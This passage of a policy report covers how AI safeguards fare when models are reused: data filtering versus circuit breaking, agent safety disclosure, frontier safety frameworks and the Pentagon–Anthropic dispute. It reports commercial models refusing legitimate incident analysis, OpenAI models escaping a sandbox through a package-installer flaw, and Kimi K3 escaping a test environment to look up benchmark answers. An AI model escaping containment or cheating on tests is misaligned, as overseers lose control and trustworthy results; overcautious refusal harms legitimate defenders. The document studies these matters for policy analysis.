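Documentation also gets shorter when models are reused. A *model card* is a page describing what a model is for, how its developer tested it and what risks it has. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that software wrote at least part of the text. A short card may be enough for a compressed copy if it links to the original. It is less adequate for a model that has been trained further,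 because the parent's safety tests may no longer reflect how the derivative behaves.

Derivatives of the same parent also resembled one another more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would not produce this pattern, so the people making derivatives probably face similar pressures, such as demand for English-language products and the convenience of default settings.

This is good evidence that use restrictions and documentation fade in some model families, although 85 per cent of the derivatives kept their parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions and did not test their behaviour, so the study does not show whether derivatives still refuse dangerous requests. A derivative with a permissive licence and a two-line model card may refuse them as its parent does.

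### What builders of AI agents disclose

Companies that turn models into agents add another stage at which safety practices can go undisclosed. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information about each of 30 agents, such as test results and protections against harmful actions. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Platforms that automate office work lacked information for 66 per cent of their entries, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. Developers of 25 agents published no results from their own safety tests, and only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

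Consumer products usually came with some protections switched on. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally left customers to choose which protections to use. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, requires a person to approve actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The platform's provider cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model, so each may assume that the other has dealt with a given risk.

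An agent may have safeguards that the index does not list, because Staufer and colleagues used only public material, did not test the agents, and got no response from most of the companies they asked to correct the entries. The index is also only indirect evidence about open-weight models, because nearly all the agents ran on closed models, whose developers can still watch for misuse.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

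Filtering the training data avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on anyone downstream. Developers filter the data before *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design but different training text.

The researchers wanted the models to know little about areas of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Software then searched the training text for those terms, and about 92 per cent of the training documents passed without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the others. In a milder version, they used a small classifier, a program trained to sort text, to readmit harmless documents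 during the last stage of training, which roughly halved the number discarded at that stage. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but performed about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

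For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied *circuit breaking* to an unfiltered model. This technique disrupts a finished model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Filtering and circuit breaking failed in different situations.

| Situation | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking after training |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated, harmless text | Protection held | Protection quickly failed |
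| Deliberate retraining to restore the knowledge | Held for up to 10,000 training steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| A document containing the answer | Model used the document | Model mostly failed to use it |
| Retraining and documents together | Failed | Failed |

The result for harmless text matters most to ordinary adopters. The hospital in the earlier example could train a filtered model on its notes without restoring the dangerous knowledge, even if it did not know about the safeguard.

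Ten thousand steps is a modest obstacle for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody with the equipment and skill to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make. That cost would discourage an amateur more than a government laboratory, which may already employ the experts needed.

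Filtering also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that it finds through a search tool. The researchers argue that such a model adds little, because a person could do the same search. However, the model might still help someone understand the results. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better than either alone, but the last row of the table also applies to the combination.

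The researchers also tried rewriting the biology documents with false information and adding them to the training text, hoping this would make the models harder to retrain than leaving the documents out. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even incorrect text gave the models enough exposure to the subject to improve their guesses.

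Removing abusive text from the training data does not reliably stop a model from being abusive, and can make some attacks easier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because technical knowledge comes from relatively few documents, whereas a model can learn a manner of speaking from almost any text. Filtering can fail even for biology, as it did in a study of gpt-oss that Casper and colleagues cite. They also complain that developers publish too little about how much text they removed for anyone to compare the results precisely.

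### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text, since a long article on cell biology might contain only two worrying sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the unwanted tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them.

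The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve what the models knew about the rest of biology. Their largest model filtered by token, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The model filtered by token scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

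Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. This is encouraging, because Casper and colleagues had asked whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much more extensive filtering. But leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than the biggest one in the experiment, and the trend may not continue that far. Medicine is also an easier case for filtering than hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training may therefore also make the model less useful to security staff.

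Rathi and Radford also found that they could train a filtered model to refuse medical questions, and that it learned to do this better than an unfiltered one. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training. If an adopter's training later weakens the refusals, the model will still have little knowledge of the filtered subject.

### Political censorship can pass to users too

Adopters inherit unwanted traits along with the safeguards. Tse and colleagues warn that biases and security weaknesses in a popular model can reappear in many products built on it, making them fail in the same way. Critics of Chinese models most often cite political censorship as an example. Luong describes Chinese policy as promoting open AI research "within bounds set by the Party", and a foreign company that adopts a Chinese model may import some of those bounds.

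How long the censorship lasts probably depends on how the developer introduced it. A model trained to avoid a subject may still contain information about it. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version trained further to answer them. If a developer left the subject out of the training data, retraining would have to supply the missing facts. The experiments on biology and medicine suggest that this could take much more work, so leaving material out of the training data could make censorship durable, as it does safeguards.

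Users are also more likely to notice a refusal to discuss Tiananmen than a slanted summary of a trade dispute, especially if they chose the model for its price and use it mainly for office work. A company that uses the model only to write software may never encounter either problem and has little reason to pay for a correction. The research on model families compares models' licences and documents rather than their answers, so it does not show how often censorship survives in derivatives.

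Unwanted political restrictions may disappear from popular derivatives faster than safeguards that rarely inconvenience anyone. Perplexity had a commercial reason to remove censorship, since its customers wanted the answers, but few customers of an ordinary business would want instructions for making a weapon.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Safeguards sometimes inconvenience legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly. Staff tried to analyse it with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

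Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. They finished an analysis in hours that would normally have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company, an advantage unrelated to refusals.

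OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had reduced its models' refusals for the test and switched off the filters it uses for customers, to measure the most the models could do. The safeguards on commercial models had therefore hindered the defenders but not the attacker.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, concluded that American companies should not restrict tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*, also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restrictions on them. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own report, advising defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack and adding that the incident was not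 an argument against safeguards on commercial services.

The incident is also weaker evidence about Chinese models than Sacks suggests. The staff compared commercial services that had filters around them with a model they controlled completely. An American open-weight model running on the same computers might have done the job, but Hugging Face does not report trying one. GLM-5.2 also had the advantage of being one of the most capable models available for download.

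The incident's implications for incentives are clearer. If a model mistakenly refuses a request in an emergency, even a customer that generally supports AI safety will look for another model. That one refusal could also influence which model the customer chooses for work unrelated to security.

Developers can reduce this problem without removing the safeguard for everyone. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved security teams fuller access to its models. Such programmes help only those the company approves. Hanna Foerster told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access than those who work on defence. Open-weight models require no application, so these models will continue to attract researchers whom the programmes exclude.

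### Protection outside the model

Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical policy research at Hugging Face, argues that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model". In his interview with Hall, he pointed to the permissions an agent receives and to *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments that limit the damage a program can do. A company that runs an open-weight model can let the model read customer records but not delete them, or require a person to approve every payment. These limits work even if the model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

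They also give the adopter much of the responsibility. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxes or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 agents they studied. Sandboxes can also fail, even when run by OpenAI, which has far more experience of such tests than most companies that download a model. In its July test, OpenAI let the models reach the outside world only through a program for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get onto the internet.

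Ghosh's argument applies best to adopters who want to be safe, because their own data and money are at risk if an agent misbehaves. It does not apply to adopters who intend harm. Casper and colleagues, who include Ghosh, note that anyone who controls a copy of a model can easily switch off the filters around it. If a malicious adopter does this, only what the developer left out of the model still gives some protection.

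Ion Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would help much either, since capable models are already available elsewhere. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies, which would be a drawback of restriction even if it worked. His argument is strongest for abilities people can already download, because restrictions can still delay the spread of abilities that only closed models have.

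Tse and colleagues recommend judging each new open-weight model by how much risk it adds to what people can already get. By that standard, a model that merely matches its open-weight competitors adds little risk, and withholding it would achieve little. But they warn that small increases can accumulate. If every developer compares its new model only with the latest open-weight one, each release can look acceptable while the models anyone can download become steadily more dangerous.

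## Whether later AI developers take up the leaders' safety frameworks

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published plan for finding and limiting the most serious risks from its models. It lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets out what the developer will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. A later developer that wants a framework has to write its own, pay people to carry it out and accept the delays it causes.

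### From two companies in 2023 to twelve in 2025

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks too. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and models that act by themselves.

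Some of the ideas moved from company to company. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, note that OpenAI's April 2025 revision credits Meta with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track, although OpenAI had written one of the first frameworks and Meta's came later. Companies that build products on other firms' models also refer to these documents. Developers of half of the 30 AI agents that Staufer and colleagues examined cited a framework of this kind, such as Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

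*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories of the Seoul promise that had not published a safety framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Inflection AI from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the promise nor published a framework. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu make some of the most widely used open-weight models, so several of the companies whose models other people are most likely to alter and pass on had published no framework.

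### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit organisation SaferAI, compared the companies' commitments in the twelve published frameworks. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). A framework scored 0 per cent on a practice it did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment such as "we will". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed all of it.

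| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic* | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI* | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta* | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind* | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI* | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

*One of the five companies that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders in capability.

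The median overall score was low, at 18 per cent. The standard is deliberately demanding, and the industry has had only a few years to develop its methods. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

AI companies have the most to gain from copying one another in governance, where the best existing provisions combined would score 75 per cent and the median score is 20. Banks and the nuclear power industry have long used board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and any AI company can read about them. Stelling and colleagues therefore suggest that companies may be failing to adopt governance methods that already exist, while risk analysis, where even the best provisions combined reach only 39 per cent, may lack methods worth adopting. If they are right, lack of knowledge is not the main reason companies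 leave out independent checks.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five leaders. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 per cent both for its management risk committee and for promising a yearly external audit. NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The leaders may have something to learn from the others, in which case good practice does not spread only from originators to adopters. Alternatively, companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to make.

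The second reading is hard to dismiss, because a company whose models are nowhere near a danger threshold loses nothing by promising to stop there. The finding is also weak evidence about the frameworks as a whole. The five leaders averaged 25 per cent overall, and the other seven averaged 15 per cent. If leadership in capability made no difference, one might expect the seven to have scored highest on about 38 criteria, but they did so on only 16. G42's result needs particular care because SaferAI helped to write its framework. SaferAI's involvement does show that practices can spread through outside specialists who carry them from one client to the next.

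Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies may do more or less in practice than they commit to in writing. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. The 2026 edition of the international report contains stronger evidence of good practice than a well-written framework. In it, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

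### What Chinese developers publish and what China requires

Chinese developers have been slower to adopt the leaders' methods. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese laboratories acknowledge tests for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is an exception, since its evaluations of frontier risks share methods with those in Britain and the United States. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has also moved closer to the leaders' practices. It told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, that the version of its latest flagship model that it released was the one that went through its final safety evaluations (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). It later helped to write Concordia AI's framework for open-weight models.

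Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies in Staufer and colleagues' index had a published safety framework, though the companies behind the others may have had unpublished internal rules.

Organisations outside the AI companies do much of the testing in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the work of one, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In July 2025 the institute released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine as medium risk, three as low and one as "controllable". It has also found serious weaknesses in Chinese models but withheld most of their names, so customers cannot use the results to choose a safer model. For 2026 it has asked an industry body, the AI Industry Alliance, to help bring in more companies.

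The alliance also organised China's main industry pledge. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious risks and be more open about what the models can do. These promises resemble the ones made in Seoul and are also voluntary.

Chinese law is stricter, but it mostly covers political content rather than dangerous capabilities. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output within political limits, and services that could sway public opinion have needed a security assessment before launch. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes such rules as a further burden on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which already struggle to get enough advanced chips. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* considers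 how the government could extend these rules to require tests for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the rules do not clearly require such tests yet.

Chinese official guidance has moved towards the leaders' concerns. China issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. In a commentary the following month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it said much more than the first version about catastrophic risks and open-source models. An official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presented the new version as in line with global trends. In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had concluded from a study of China's new AI safety institute that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems while taking different forms in each. These ideas have certainly reached China,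 but it is harder to find Chinese companies that have delayed or weakened a product because of them.

### Openness and control in Beijing

The Chinese government could stop a company from releasing a model's weights but has not done so, and foreign observers disagree about why. Some took President Xi's call to encourage "open source and openness", in a speech on 17 July 2026, as a decision to support open-weight models whatever the risk. Graham Webster disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), noting that Xi turned next to the need for security and control and ended with a call to guard against loss of control. China's regulation of generative AI likewise commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". The Mandarin word for security usually also means safety.

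According to Webster, Beijing wants both the benefits of open model releases and control over their risks, and has not decided how to balance the two. Open releases have brought Chinese companies foreign users, investors and talent, and they undercut expensive American rivals. Officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience must get past identity checks and surveillance, with or without an AI model. He thinks the government is more likely to act if open-weight models become a serious cyber threat to China itself. A Chinese developer that wants to keep publishing its weights therefore has a reason to guard against its models being used for hacking, even if no law requires it.

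### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In the clearest case of such care, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results on Moonshot's own test, which requires a model to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
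| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Moonshot gave up an ability it had already built and measured, which is more than most frameworks commit developers to do. But the sacrifice was small. Although the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who switched from Kimi K3 to the released model would still gain a great deal.

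Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, because the full version of its model would have beaten DeepSeek's and the released version does not. However, this restraint depends on what DeepSeek does. If DeepSeek publishes a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot could match it without breaking its own rule.

The cut may also be easier to reverse than the data filtering described in the previous section. According to the company's announcement on Kimi, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a lot more training. Moonshot therefore probably left the material out of this later stage, and K3.1 Pro still has whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking from its original training text. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could try to add the rest.

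### Why a later developer might hold back

Two months earlier, another Chinese company, Zhipu, had promoted GLM-5.3 by saying that it outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Zhipu advertised the ability that Moonshot reduced, although both companies answer to the same government and sell to similar customers.

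Moonshot's timing is consistent with fear of state action. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. In August Kimi K3 drew attention for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model had also helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking without objecting. Another model with no visible restraint would have given both Washington and Beijing a reason to intervene. This evidence is circumstantial, since Moonshot itself mentioned only the risk of misuse.

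Customers gave Moonshot little reason to cut the model's hacking skills, but they did not punish the company much for doing so. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, so Moonshot could still sell it to programmers. Suppliers do adopt safety practices when business customers ask for them. Staufer and colleagues found that certificates for information security and similar standards were more common among agents than safety frameworks, and only five of the 30 agents had no such certificates documented. A company buying office software wants proof that its data will be secure, but it has less reason to ask whether the supplier has a plan to prevent its AI from helping someone make biological weapons.

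Imitation explains the form of the frameworks better than their timing. Companies borrowed one another's headings and criteria, as the theories of imitation discussed earlier predict, but many published only after promising governments in Seoul that they would. Moonshot may have got the idea of leaving hacking material out of its training data from published research on data filtering or from American companies. It may equally have thought of this itself, since it is a fairly obvious way to make a model worse at hacking.

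Law came too late to explain most of the spread, but it may affect whether companies keep their frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give their frameworks to regulators. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. European law alone has not made European companies careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the French company Mistral last, and also gave failing grades to xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The index covers more than frameworks, however, and new laws may take longer to have an effect.

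### How the leaders' promises weakened

The leaders' safety frameworks, which a later developer might copy, change over time. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025. In February the company committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders access to certain information. The February draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final August version no longer contained them.

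The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework replaced the names of the councils that review the company's decisions with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if others did not. Unlike the other two companies, it published a long explanation of its change.

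OpenAI's framework has a similar loophole. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the 2025 version allows the chief executive to overrule the company's safety advisers and release more dangerous systems, especially if other developers have already done so. Still, OpenAI's managers do sometimes accept a delay, as they did when the company stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision depended on their judgement at the time.

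Under rules of this kind, a later developer's behaviour can affect the originator's. If a rival releases a dangerous model with weak protections, the rules allow the leader to relax its own, and the next company will compare itself with both. Some researchers fear that standards could fall this way without anyone deciding to lower them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers, has argued, by contrast, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its rivals proceed anyway.

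Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, expect safety practice to decline even where the written rules stay the same. They take the idea from a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in its rocket boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Eventually engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was dangerous, whereas earlier the launch team would have had to prove it was safe. Barkett and colleagues think commercial competition and rivalry with China are having the same effect on AI companies, where each release without a disaster makes the next easier to approve.

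The paper's three cases, Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, all ended badly, so they show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster, as the paper acknowledges. Naval aviation, by contrast, tightened its safety practices in the late 1950s under pressure from its own accident figures, but AI companies have fewer such figures to learn from.

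### Whether auditors and laws can hold developers to their word

Outside audits could at least show whether a company follows its framework, but few frameworks provide for them. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit.

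The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when an auditor is too close to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis it was responsible for, and its managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues therefore want evaluators whose funding and access do not depend on the AI companies, and who can publish what they find. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the regulator and the industry. But the board mostly acts after a crash, and stopping an unsafe AI model before release would take a body with the power to block it.

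SB-53's fine of $1 million is small beside the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. The law also punishes a company for breaking its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in the text. A law that also set minimum contents for frameworks would avoid this problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the European Union's AI Act as an example, because it requires every developer of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. A company that complies then need not fear that a European competitor will gain by doing less.

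Felstead also wants competitors to test one another's models, share accident reports and agree on when to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Companies hesitate to go further because an agreement to slow down could look like an illegal agreement to limit supply, so Felstead proposes legal protection for cooperation on safety. Such cooperation might help later developers more than the leaders, since later developers could use tests that they cannot afford to design themselves.

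### Who signed the White House Accord and the Paris Call

Two voluntary agreements in the autumn of 2026 tried to strengthen these promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. France announced the second agreement, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), on 9 November. The company and country names below come from *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) and *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

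| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Governments | United States | Six, including France and Canada |
| Main promises | Internal controls, internal and outside audits, board oversight | Ways to shut systems down, outside tests "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents |
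| Notable absences | Microsoft, Mistral and all Chinese developers | Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China |

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still bring real change for OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, whose frameworks did not mention internal audit. According to Open Magazine, the White House is also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

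All six companies had published a framework before they signed the accord, so it deepens what some companies already promise but does not bring in new ones. The Paris Call reaches a little further. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. "Where appropriate" is also the kind of wording that lost companies marks in Stelling and colleagues' study. The most interesting signatory is Mistral, which made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024 and had still not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues checked.

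## Military users of frontier and open-weight AI

Four days before President Trump and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company's models from its supply chain. Anthropic had refused to drop two restrictions on how the armed forces could use them. An army that downloads an open-weight model avoids such disputes because it needs nothing more from the developer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is therefore a good test of whether a contract can bind an organisation to the safety rules of a far less powerful developer.

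### What a contract adds to a model

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described their safeguards in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The commercial version of Claude combines safety training, a usage policy and monitoring software that can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also cannot change or shut down a model once it is running on a Pentagon system.

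Paid access normally lets a developer monitor for misuse, but Claude Gov was closer to a downloaded model in this respect. The table compares it with R1, DeepSeek's open-weight model.

| | Claude Gov | Downloaded copy of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards trained into the model | Yes | Yes, but the user can train them away |
| Monitoring by the developer | No | No |
| Use restrictions | Two main bans, in a contract | None in the licence |
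| Can the developer alter or switch off the installed model? | No | No |
| Can the developer refuse this user the next model? | Yes | Only by not publishing it |

Most of Anthropic's leverage comes from what the last row describes. The company cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one, so a customer who wants newer models must maintain a good relationship with Anthropic.

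A developer cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded, even if they break its licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models used to forbid military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had nevertheless built a military assistant called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Meta said this broke its rules. DeepSeek had also forbidden military use in the licence of some earlier models, but it released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such term.

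### From the autumn talks to the March designation

Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the Pentagon. By January 2026 the rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they still forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. For nearly two years the restrictions caused little trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

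The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

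Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the department would have no reason to compel the supply of a product it considered too dangerous to buy.

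Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

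Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The determination relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called the company a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security. Yet on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

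### The reasons each side gave

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

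The Pentagon mainly argued that the law, not a company's terms of service, should limit what the armed forces do. In his memo, Michael expressed concern that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also accused the company of wanting a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in one military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

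The government retreated from some of this in court, conceding that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also did not contradict Anthropic's evidence that the company had no access to installed copies. The government then relied mainly on its distrust of Anthropic, which it feared might quietly build its own moral and political judgements into a model before delivering it.

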